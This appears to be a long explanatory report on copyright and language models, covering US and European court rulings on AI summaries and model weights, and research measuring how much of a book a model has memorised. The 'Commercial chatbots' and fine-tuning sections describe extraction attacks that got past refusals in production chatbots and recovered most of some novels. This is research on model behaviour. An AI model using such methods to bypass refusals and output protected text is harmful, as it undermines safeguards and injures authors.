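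An invented detail doesn't become free to copy because other texts repeat it. Encyclopedias and fan sites report that Harry goes to Hogwarts, so a model retrained without Rowling's novels would still learn it. The detail is in both the forget set and the retain set, but it is still part of what Rowling created.

A quiz on a year of newspaper reports would be in a very different position from the *Seinfeld* book, because the quiz's answers would be true. But a news summary can still infringe by copying how an article arranges its facts, as in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline Business Data* (1999). Nikkei publishes business news in Japanese. Comline sold English "abstracts" of Japanese news, and many followed Nikkei's articles so closely that they were nearly translations. The Second Circuit set the facts aside and compared the rest. It found that Comline's writers had generally kept Nikkei's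 order and grouping of the facts, and it held that all but two of the abstracts in dispute infringed. The other two reported facts from the articles without following their structure.

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in the newspapers' lawsuits, cites *Comline* for the rule that summarising and recasting facts does not infringe. That is a fair account of the rule, but Comline lost most of the case under it. A rival that reworded the invented bridge report sentence by sentence, in the original order, would therefore be taking a risk.

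### ChatGPT's version of *A Game of Thrones*

On 27 October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, applied this law to a chatbot. A group of authors including George R.R. Martin, John Grisham and David Baldacci had sued OpenAI for training on their books and for what ChatGPT wrote about those books. OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the claim about outputs. Dike, Ding and Webb report in *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss* that OpenAI objected that the complaint neither attached nor quoted any infringing output and did not explain how any output resembled protected expression.

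OpenAI also argued that a summary does not infringe merely because it is a summary. Awesome Capital's *OpenAI must face copyright infringement* (2025) reports OpenAI's example, Mary Roberts Rinehart's mystery *The Door*, whose last chapter one could summarise as "the butler did it". Nobody would call that summary infringement. It sits near the top of Hand's ladder, where almost nothing of Rinehart's particular story remains.

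The authors had filed sample outputs with their reply, and Stein treated these as part of the complaint. He examined two in detail. The first was a summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, the first novel in a fantasy series. It described the kingdom, its capital and the opening attack by the White Walkers, and followed the main plotlines through named characters and places. The second was an outline for an alternative sequel to another novel in the series, *A Clash of Kings*. In ChatGPT's version, titled "A Dance with Shadows", a distant relative of the Targaryen family raises an army to take the throne, and Robb Stark unexpectedly allies with Renly Baratheon.

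Stein held that a more discerning observer could find both outputs substantially similar to Martin's work, because they used his plot, characters and setting. He added in a footnote that the ordinary observer test would have given the same result. He conceded that the summary left out many of the twists, but thought it "conveys the overall tone and feel of the original work".

That phrase is the weakest part of his reasoning about the summary. A plain plot description of a few hundred words can report who dies in a long novel but can hardly reproduce its tone. The summary's use of Martin's particular characters and events is a better ground. The events in the sequel outline are new, so the similarity there has to rest mainly on characters and setting. ChatGPT could not have memorised a passage by Martin describing that alliance, because he never wrote one. A model could also have learned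 who Robb Stark is from an encyclopedia, so removing the novels from its training would not necessarily stop it from writing about him.

The ruling let the claim continue but did not find that OpenAI had infringed. On a motion to dismiss, a judge asks only whether the complaint states a plausible claim. Stein (2025) explains in *Opinion & Order*, a later decision in the same litigation, that the court assumes the factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and does not choose between two plausible readings. But when the judge has the works, the judge can compare them and dismiss a claim if no reasonable jury could find them similar. Stein made that comparison and still denied the motion, so the ruling also implies that a reasonable jury could find the works similar.

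He expressly left open whether fair use would excuse the outputs. He also did not find that every output the authors complained about met the test. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?* notes his caveat that others were much less detailed than the two he examined, so a summary of a different novel could still fail.

### Would Wikipedia infringe too?

Matthew Sag, a copyright professor at Emory University, called the ruling an assault on the distinction between ideas and expression in fiction. His objection, which Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* quotes at length, starts from the length of the summary. ChatGPT summarized a 694-page novel in about 580 words. Wikipedia's plot summary of the same book has about 800 words and covers much the same material, including Ned Stark's execution, Jon Snow's time at the Wall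 and Daenerys Targaryen's transformation. If ChatGPT's summary is substantially similar to the novel, it is hard to see how Wikipedia's would not be too.

He also objected to the precedents. Stein had compared ChatGPT's summary to works in two earlier cases that summarisers lost, while admitting that ChatGPT's was less detailed. One case concerned a 128-page guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*, which recounted episodes at length. The other concerned illustrated children's versions of classic novels, produced by Fredrik Colting, who had also written about the elderly Holden Caulfield. Both gave readers far more of the original than ChatGPT's 580-word summary did.

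The authors can answer that copyright has never exempted short texts, and that the summary is much more specific than the pattern Hand left unprotected in *Nichols*. "Noble families fight over a throne" is an idea, but a sequence of named people doing particular things, in the order Martin devised, is closer to his plot. The authors can also point out that Wikipedia has other defences. It is a free reference work, and *RDR Books* suggests that a judge would be sympathetic to a guide that takes no more than it needs.

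This last reply addresses Wikipedia's liability but not Sag's main point, because an editor who relies on fair use has already accepted that a summary takes protected expression. Techdirt adds that a fair use ruling can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to obtain, so the defense is little help to someone with a small website. On the 580-word summary, Sag seems to have the stronger argument, because so little of the novel's developed detail survives at that length. His objection is weaker against the sequel outline. The outline gives Martin's characters a new adventure, which is a use that authors ordinarily license, and nothing in an encyclopedia's plot section closely resembles it.

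Sag (2026) has since filed *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* in the same litigation. He supports neither party but maintains that the training itself was highly transformative and that courts should judge it by what models output under realistic conditions. OpenAI has meanwhile adopted a version of the Wikipedia comparison. OpenAI (2026) asked Stein for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial where the important facts are undisputed, and argued that ChatGPT's summaries are no different from those anyone can read online for free and have not hurt sales of the books. This argument bears more on fair use, where market harm counts, than on similarity, because the existence of other free summaries doesn't show that ChatGPT's take nothing protected.

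### Summaries of the news

In April 2025, six months before the Martin ruling, Judge Stein reached the opposite result in a case about journalism. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, had complained that ChatGPT produced "abridgments" of its articles. Stein held that no reasonable jury could find these substantially similar to the articles. *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (IPWatchdog, 2025) reports that he dismissed the claim with prejudice, so the newsroom cannot bring it again.

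Both rulings came at the same early stage, so comparing them is informative. In October OpenAI relied on the April decision, and Stein explained in a footnote why the cases differed. The news summaries had repeated only unprotected elements such as facts, and they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, whereas Martin's plot and characters were protected. A model can thus infringe a novel's copyright by summarizing its main events, even if a similar summary of a news article would not infringe.

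The April ruling doesn't protect every summary of a news story. OpenAI's lawyers now say it rejected the idea that the company's models infringe by summarising facts, which is accurate as long as the summary copies only facts. If ChatGPT had kept an article's structure and rewritten it line by line, *Comline* would have been the closer precedent.

Judge Colleen McMahon, of the same court, ruled on such a mixture on 13 November 2025. News and magazine publishers had sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, over what they called "substitutive summaries" by its Command models. Cohere replied that Command took facts from the articles and put them into new sentences. McMahon refused to dismiss the claim. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) describes the 75 examples she relied on. Fifty reproduced articles verbatim, and the other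 25 combined verbatim copying with close paraphrase. Because whole paragraphs matched, she rejected Cohere's claim that the texts shared only facts.

McMahon did not hold that a genuine restatement of facts could infringe, though some reports made her decision sound broader. *Déjà Sue* (2025), a note by the law firm Miller Johnson, has the subtitle "AI Summaries Fail to Dodge Copyright Infringement", but a text that includes entire copied paragraphs is not really a summary. Her ruling is compatible with Stein's in April. It also means that a developer who tells a court that its model only summarises may have to explain outputs that are not summaries.

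The 2026 orders in the news cases have not changed how the court treats facts. *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (Whitford, 2026) reports that in August Stein stopped the *New York Times* and a group of regional papers from alleging that Microsoft was more deeply involved in OpenAI's training. That dispute was about who is responsible for the training, not about summaries.

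The larger question is now before the judge on summary judgment. OpenAI argues in its memorandum that no newspaper can stop ChatGPT from telling people that Gustavo Dudamel is to be music director of the New York Philharmonic. It also defends ChatGPT's web-browsing feature, which fetches current pages and writes answers from them, by saying that it extracts facts. The publishers reply that the companies copied entire articles, for both training and browsing, to serve the articles' own purpose of delivering news, according to the summary in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). That objection does not depend on owning the facts. A court could accept that every answer contains only unprotected facts and still find the copying behind it unlawful, much as the Third Circuit did with ROSS's training memos.

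Deleting an article from the model's weights would also make no difference when ChatGPT's browsing feature fetches the page and summarises it, because the protected wording then comes from the page. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a proposed brief, supporting neither side, from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The Foundation's position is that the training was likely fair use but that reproducing fetched pages in answers likely is not. At the start of November 2026 the parties were still waiting for Stein's decision.

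## How much protected text have language models memorised, and how is it measured?

The *New York Times* got GPT-4 to continue its taxi investigation almost word for word, which shows that models can memorise protected articles. But one passage doesn't show how much else a model has memorised. Anyone removing a work needs to measure how much of it the model has memorised, then measure again afterwards to check the removal. Researchers have mostly measured books, and the amount they found memorised ranges from almost nothing to an entire novel.

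### Prefixes and suffixes

The usual test takes a 100-token passage from the training data and splits it in half. The first 50 tokens are the prefix and the last 50 are the suffix. A researcher gives the model the prefix, and extraction succeeds if the model continues with the suffix. In older studies the model always output its most probable next token, so each passage got a single yes or no. Chatbots usually choose among the likely tokens at random, though, and can continue the same prefix in many ways. Newer studies therefore calculate how probable the exact suffix is, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

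*p* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>50</sub>

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability the model gives to the suffix's first token after the prefix, *p*<sub>2</sub> is the probability of the second token after the prefix and the first token, and so on. With an open model, a researcher can get all 50 probabilities by running the passage through the model once, without generating any text.

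If every token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.9, the whole suffix has a probability of 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.005, and the model would produce it about once in 200 attempts. That is very high for 50 exact tokens, because ordinary prose could continue in several ways at almost every step. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues count a suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.001, so this one qualifies. A 50-token suffix needs an average probability of about 0.87 per token to reach that threshold. At 0.9 per token, a suffix twice as long would have a probability of only about 0.00003 and would not qualify, so the threshold is meaningful only for a fixed length.

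A low probability matters less if someone can keep trying. If each attempt produces the suffix with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts all miss with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of seeing the suffix at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For the suffix in the example, that is about 40% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 1,000. However, someone who didn't already have the book would not know which of the 1,000 answers was the real text.

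### Fourteen models and 200 books

Cooper and colleagues ran this test on the full text of 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked 100 of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window through each book about ten characters at a time, which gave roughly 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

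Averages across a collection make memorisation look negligible even when a model has memorised some books almost entirely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, and its coverage of most of the 200 books tested was below 2%. But its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Richard Kadrey was one of the authors who sued Meta, and coverage of his novel *Sandman Slim* was under 0.4% in every model.

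Models also differed in how much of the same book they had memorised. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba covered about 4% and 6%. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of similar size, although Meta had trained all of them on Books3. A book's presence in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a model can recite. The most heavily memorised books are often popular ones, and some models that had memorised little else of a book could still reproduce widely quoted passages from it.

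To check that they were not counting lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. No suffix came near the threshold except in copyright notices and popular quotations.

The coverage test supplies the book's text for every prefix, so high coverage doesn't mean that anyone can get a continuous copy of the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover the first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B in one run, starting from a few words of its opening line. A short program asked for 50 tokens at a time and fed the model's output back as the next prompt. It used beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once instead of choosing at random. The only other text supplied was a new chapter heading whenever the output was about to stop at the end of a chapter. The output matched the 304-page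 book with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers regard this as an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested.

### Commercial chatbots

Companies train their chatbots to refuse to recite books, and some also filter the output. Outsiders also cannot choose beam search or see the token probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening sentence or two of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They compared the accumulated output with the book, counting only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 matching words in the right order.

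| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered | Longest block | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 began reciting when asked, but the researchers had to get past refusals in the other two models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table should not be read as a ranking.

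Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, but most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was still about 3,700 words. These figures may not hold for newer chatbots. Anthropic's chat service no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet by late November 2025, though the method still worked on some of the tested systems in December.

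### Almost the same words

The exact-match test counts even trivial differences as misses. For instance, Llama 2 70B tends to add a space after a dash in one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, which is enough to fail the test. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also accept a continuation if inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens would turn it into the real suffix.

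The probability of near-verbatim extraction is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations close enough to the original text. There are too many to add up, since even two replacements in a 50-token suffix allow more than a trillion variants. Estimating the sum by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts for a single passage. The researchers instead use beam search to find the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those that are close enough. This gives a lower bound because the search can miss some variants.

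Near-verbatim copies are common. For one passage of *Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact suffix with a probability of 0.14 but a near-verbatim version with a probability of at least 0.72. In Llama 2 70B, testing for near-verbatim copies found 1,606 passages of the novel that the exact test had missed. For 1,289 of them, the model would never have produced the exact wording under the sampling rule the researchers used. Including near-verbatim copies also raised the share of Wikipedia passages extracted from OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, from 1.42% to 2.57%. The share stayed close to zero for articles written after the model was trained.

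This matters for removal because a developer could train a model until it never reproduced a passage exactly, and the model might still produce the passage with a comma moved. That difference would hardly matter to a court comparing the two texts.

### How long does a match have to be?

Five matching words are poor evidence of memorisation. A model that had never seen the invented report of the Corrin footbridge could easily write "fell into the river at" in a story about a bridge. Coincidence quickly becomes less plausible as a match gets longer, because each extra word multiplies the ways the sentence could have gone. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words.

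Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often short matches are wrongly counted as memorisation. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also for 1.8% of comparable passages written after its training ended. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were thus false positives.

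One proposal is to test for memorisation by direct comparison instead of a fixed rule. A researcher collects *N* passages that the model cannot have trained on but that resemble the suspect passage in source, format and length, then calculates the probability the model assigns to each passage. If *k* of them score at least as high as the suspect passage, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(*N* + 1). If none of 999 comparison passages scores as high, the researcher can claim memorisation with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a false alarm. The test's reliability depends on how closely the comparison passages resemble the suspect passage. The model may also have memorised a passage that the test does not detect.

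The comparison also detects prompts that give away the answer. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not it trained on that sentence, so both groups score equally high and no text counts as memorised.

To measure memorisation of whole books, the researchers compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 70B gave their text with those it gave a similar book outside its training data. This put the thresholds for counting a 50-token suffix as memorised between 10<sup>−27</sup> and 10<sup>−21</sup>, far below the 0.001 used in the earlier study. A passage can be demonstrably memorised and still be so improbable that sampling would never produce it in practice. The researchers would call a passage extractable only if a realistic number of attempts is nearly certain to produce it. A complaint about a chatbot's outputs mainly involves extractable passages, but a complaint that the weights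 contain a copy could also cover memorised passages that are not extractable.

The 37-word minimum is a standard of evidence and has no legal force. In *Infopaq*, the EU's Court of Justice thought an 11-word extract could be protected. But someone could copy far more than 37 words of Rural's telephone listings without taking anything that copyright protects.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

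Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of copyrighted books. The paper, co-authored by Columbia copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, also suggested that such output could substitute for buying a book. Authors Alliance quoted that passage in *On Memorization* in May 2026. People preparing lawsuits began asking A. Feder Cooper, lead author of the 200-book study, whether they could rely on *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Cooper responded in September with *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), arguing that the 85–90% figure rests on an invalid measurement.

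Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on a small set of examples that each paired a plot summary with the passage it summarised. This taught the models to expand summaries into prose. The researchers then split 81 books, none of them used in the examples, into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o summarised each excerpt at about half its length, and the fine-tuned models wrote 100 versions of the excerpt from that summary.

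A program compared every version with the entire book and marked each run of five or more matching words. The 85–90% figure is the share of a book's words covered by at least one match. By then, each model had generated roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains.

Cooper objects that five-word matches are not good evidence of memorisation, even when thousands of them are pooled. Liu and colleagues reported coverage of 20–51% for 24 of the 243 book–model pairs, although no single answer in those pairs matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

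The prompts may also have leaked the text. Suppose a summary of the bridge report includes the words "312 households lost power on the east bank by breakfast". A model that had never seen the report might well write "312 households on the east bank had no power", which matches nine words of the original. Liu and colleagues discarded matching text if the prompt contained the same run of five words, but the longest run this answer shares with the summary is four words, "on the east bank", so all nine would count as memorised. The newspaper could hardly claim copyright in those words anyway, because of merger.

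A test on books published after the models were trained would reveal both problems, but Liu and colleagues did not run one. They did fine-tune the models on computer-written stories, and described the result as near-zero extraction. Cooper points out that GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was still 19.4% in that experiment. That is not close to zero, which suggests that the measure picks up much more than memorisation.

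Cooper also doubts that the output could replace a book. The matches are scattered through other text, possibly out of order, and only someone who has the book can pick them out or write the summaries. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o runs alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 a book. This objection applies to Liu and colleagues' method but not to extraction in general, since Ahmed and colleagues extracted three-quarters of a novel from Gemini for $2.44.

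Cooper does accept the longest matches, which run to about 460 words in a single answer, as genuine extraction. Cooper also finds it plausible that fine-tuning could expose a great deal of memorised text. In earlier work, Cooper and colleagues used fine-tuning to extract pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

Liu and colleagues do not appear to have replied directly. A later version of their paper does not mention the critique but contains new data on the same points. In the tests where they fine-tuned the models on Haruki Murakami's books and tried to extract other authors' work, average coverage was 49%. Matches of five to nine words made up 77% of that coverage, and matches of 20 words or more made up 12%, which suggests that the longer matches cover only about 6% of an average book. Matches that meet the 37-word minimum must cover even less. Long matches covered much more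 of a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in matches of 50 words or more, and 44% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

To check for coincidence, Liu and colleagues also scored books against text that the models had written from summaries of unrelated books. Average coverage was 11%, so coincidence alone doesn't explain averages of 35% (for models fine-tuned on the same author's other books) or 49%, though it could account for a good part of them. This check cannot detect leaks from a book's own summary, because it used summaries of other books.

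They tested for leaks by checking whether summaries closer to the original produced longer matches, and found almost no relationship. But they used only the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper had never attributed the long matches to leaks. The new version still has no test on books published after training.

Cooper is right about the headline figure, which does not measure the share of a book that a model has memorised. But the long matches show that these models hold large parts of some novels, which ordinary use does not reveal. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Its coverage reached 92% before Meta's chatbot training, while the chatbot version scored only 10–25% on the books they tested. After fine-tuning on Murakami, coverage rose again to 50–80%. The five-word measure inflates all of these numbers, and fine-tuning on novels may make a model better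 at imitating literary prose. Even so, such a large recovery suggests that the chatbot training suppressed much of the text without removing it.

### Lower bounds and unsorted text

A careful extraction measurement gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorised, because it covers only the prompts that researchers tried. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, they measured coverage of about 12.5% of the book. With 800-token prefixes and the same weights, coverage was nearly 80%. A researcher who tested an unlearning method with short prefixes could therefore miss most of the text that remained.

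The figures also include any extracted text, whether or not it is the author's own expression. Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The only passages they could extract were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. A court would exclude these in filtration. Many examples in extraction studies also come from *The Great Gatsby*, which is no longer under copyright in the United States.

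To measure how much protected expression a model has memorised, someone would have to filter the extracted passages as the court did in *Altai*. Filtering would change the measured amount little for most novels but could change it a lot for a news report.

Extraction scores can also miss material that copyright protects. Ahmed and colleagues scored GPT-4.1 at zero on *A Game of Thrones*. Yet the model's output retold the opening chapter in new sentences, including the scene in which the young knight Ser Waymar faces the White Walkers alone and dies. Under Judge Stein's ruling on ChatGPT's summary of the same novel, such a retelling could infringe.

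## What do the current lawsuits say about copies inside models and about removing them?

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of one Harry Potter novel. Courts disagree about whether that makes a model a copy of the book in the legal sense. If the weights are an infringing copy, the author can ask a court to order them changed or destroyed, but if only the outputs infringe, a good output filter might be enough.

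### What training takes from a text

In its September 2026 summary judgment memorandum against the book authors, OpenAI told Judge Stein that its aim in training was to derive "broad, unprotectable statistical patterns related to language". It said the model stores no particular excerpt, because each one only adjusts the weights slightly. OpenAI measures progress mainly by the loss on text the model has never trained on, which it compares to a student sitting the real exam after working through practice papers. In its memorandum against the newspapers, OpenAI adds that training also extracts "facts about the world". On this account, a trained model contains nothing that a copyright owner could ask to have removed.

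Rightsholders say the model weights store their expression. The *New York Times* alleged in 2023 that OpenAI's models had memorised its articles, and the plaintiffs in one lawsuit against Stability AI alleged that its image generator, Stable Diffusion, compressed and stored protected expression from training images.

Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a "pattern" can be very general or very specific. A general one is that every frame of 4K video is 3,840 pixels wide, which nobody owns. A specific one is that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, and a model that learns enough patterns like this has memorised the book. OpenAI's description of the mechanism can therefore be accurate without supporting its conclusion. Its comparison with exams has the same weakness, because a student who does well in the real exam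 may also know a practice paper by heart.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised very little of most of the 200 books that Cooper and colleagues tested, so the rightsholders' account is too broad if it means that a model stores everything it trains on. Whether a model holds a work's expression has to be established separately for each work, and often for each passage.

### Is a model that can recite a work a copy of it?

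The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a physical object that holds a work in lasting form, by any storage method known when the Act passed or developed later, and from which people can perceive the work directly or with the help of a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model fits this definition for every work it has memorised. A JPEG file is a copy of a photograph even though nobody can see the photograph by reading the file's numbers. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls were not copies of the music because people did not read them as they read a score, but Congress brought the rolls within copyright the following year.

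They concede that a model differs from a folder of JPEGs. The same software can open any JPEG without further information from the user, but nobody can list everything a model has memorised or say which weights hold a given passage. They think this difference doesn't matter legally, because the test under the statute is whether someone can get the work out, not how it is stored. They do not conclude that such models infringe, since a model can be a copy and still be lawful under fair use. They consider fair use a better way to protect developers than denying that the copy exists.

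A model gives a memorised passage a far higher probability than comparable passages it never trained on, so the information must come from the model. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *Times*'s claim by suggesting that a toothpick infringes too, since anyone who measures one at exactly the right point and converts the length into text can find that day's lead article. With a toothpick, however, the article would come entirely from the choice of where to measure, and the same method would produce any other text just as easily.

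Oren Bracha, a law professor at the University of Texas, objects on different grounds. According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026), he argues that treating a model as a copy focuses on physical copying, while copyright is concerned with expression. A related argument is that a technical reproduction that communicates nothing to anybody does not use the work "as a work". This is persuasive for the temporary copies a training program makes, which no one reads, but less so when a model recites a novel on request, because the user then receives the author's expression.

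Haviv and colleagues, who are Israeli computer scientists and lawyers, argue that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Mathematical results show that some learning tasks require a model to retain information about its training data, but they can't show whether that information is protected expression. The same objection applies to raw extraction scores, which include unprotected text.

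Haviv and colleagues' objection to extraction itself is more contestable. They argue that recovering a work from a model does not prove the model holds a copy, because whoever runs the attack contributes knowledge and effort. For instance, Cooper and colleagues extracted *The Great Gatsby* with prompts taken from the book itself. Haviv and colleagues compare a model to an encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to. The PDF contains all the information in the original but is arguably not a copy. They also mention a hard drive with a deleted file that an expert could still reconstruct.

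How well these comparisons hold depends on how much the prompt supplies. Researchers recovered the first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B by supplying a few words of its opening line and some chapter headings, which cannot contain the other 300 pages. In effect, the start of a famous book served as the key to that file. The encrypted PDF is a better comparison for passages that a statistical test can detect but that no realistic number of attempts would produce. A model after imperfect unlearning resembles the deleted file, because ordinary prompts no longer produce the text but a specialist can still recover it.

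### Munich and London

In November 2025 two European courts reached opposite conclusions within a week. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had supplied the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", in response to simple requests. The court held that both the lyrics memorised in the models and the lyrics in the answers infringed copyright, as RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports.

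Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the judges noted token probabilities often close to 100% for the memorised lyrics, evidence similar to the measurements researchers use. OpenAI relied on an exception in German and EU law that allows copying for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of texts for information such as patterns and trends. The court accepted that the exception exists for analysis but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the model afterwards, because keeping them serves no further analysis. The judges also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs because the prompts were so simple. Haviv and colleagues' argument about the user's contribution would therefore have had little support in this case.

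*Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided in London on 4 November, concerned Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs, dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available for download. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a file can be an infringing copy, but she held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had.

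The reasoning conflicts less than the results suggest. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it would have infringed copyright if Stability had done so in Britain, not because the weights contained its photographs. Smith therefore did not decide how the law treats a model that has demonstrably memorised a work. A British judge could treat a model shown to reproduce a novel as a copy of that novel and still agree with Smith about the photographs.

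The Munich court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a US company whose software generates songs. *The Freelance*, a journalists' union magazine, describes the ruling in *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The judges found that Suno had infringed copyright in six compositions by copying them for training, by memorising them in the model, by offering the model to the public, and through its outputs. They compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but remains a copy. Because the training took place in the United States, they had to apply American law to it, and they rejected the fair use defence after 30 pages of analysis. A US court need not follow that analysis, and Suno's position was unusually weak because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs.

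Both November rulings went to appeal. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law and tax firm. According to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, the appeal was likely to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. In London, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for Germany, but the Munich judges did not refer the case because they thought the law was clear enough. They mentioned that a Hungarian case already before the Court, C-250/25, would address the same questions, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In that case, a publisher sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot that drew on a news article.

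### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on books and training in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that Anthropic's trained models retained "compressed" copies of their books, but he still held that the training was fair use. Cooper and Grimmelmann had said a court could do this, and the ruling shows that proving a model is a copy isn't enough to win the case.

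Alsup also did not require training to avoid expression. The authors objected that Anthropic wanted their books for the quality of the writing, not just for facts or ideas. He replied that copyright does not forbid people from reading the classics for their expression, remembering them, and writing in a blend of what they have learned. But he stressed that the authors did not allege that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had given any user an infringing copy. Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent that. He said it would have been a different case if infringing text had reached users.

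In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also called training highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books. But he rejected Meta's claim that it had used only the unprotected, functional side of the books. Word choice, word order and syntax are how authors express themselves, so a program that learns statistical relationships between words is learning from expression. His reasoning counts against the developers' account but does not prove the rightsholders' claim about storage, because a model can learn from a sentence without storing it.

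The evidence on storage favoured Meta. The plaintiffs' expert used prompts designed to extract training text, but could not get Meta's models to produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. That fits the later finding that models had memorised almost nothing of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. If J.K. Rowling had been a plaintiff, an expert testing her first Harry Potter novel on Llama 3.1 70B would have given Chhabria very different evidence.

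Chhabria ruled for Meta mainly because the authors had not shown real harm to their sales. He thought another plaintiff might win by proving market dilution, in which a flood of AI-written books reduces demand for human ones even if none of them copies anything. Removing every plaintiff's book from a model would not address that complaint, since the model could still generate competing novels.

### Twenty-four outputs in 20 million conversations

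Neither Californian ruling binds Judge Stein in New York, who has much more evidence about outputs. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the news publishers and the authors in the book cases asked him for summary judgment. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports the publishers' claim that the companies took 10.8 million works.

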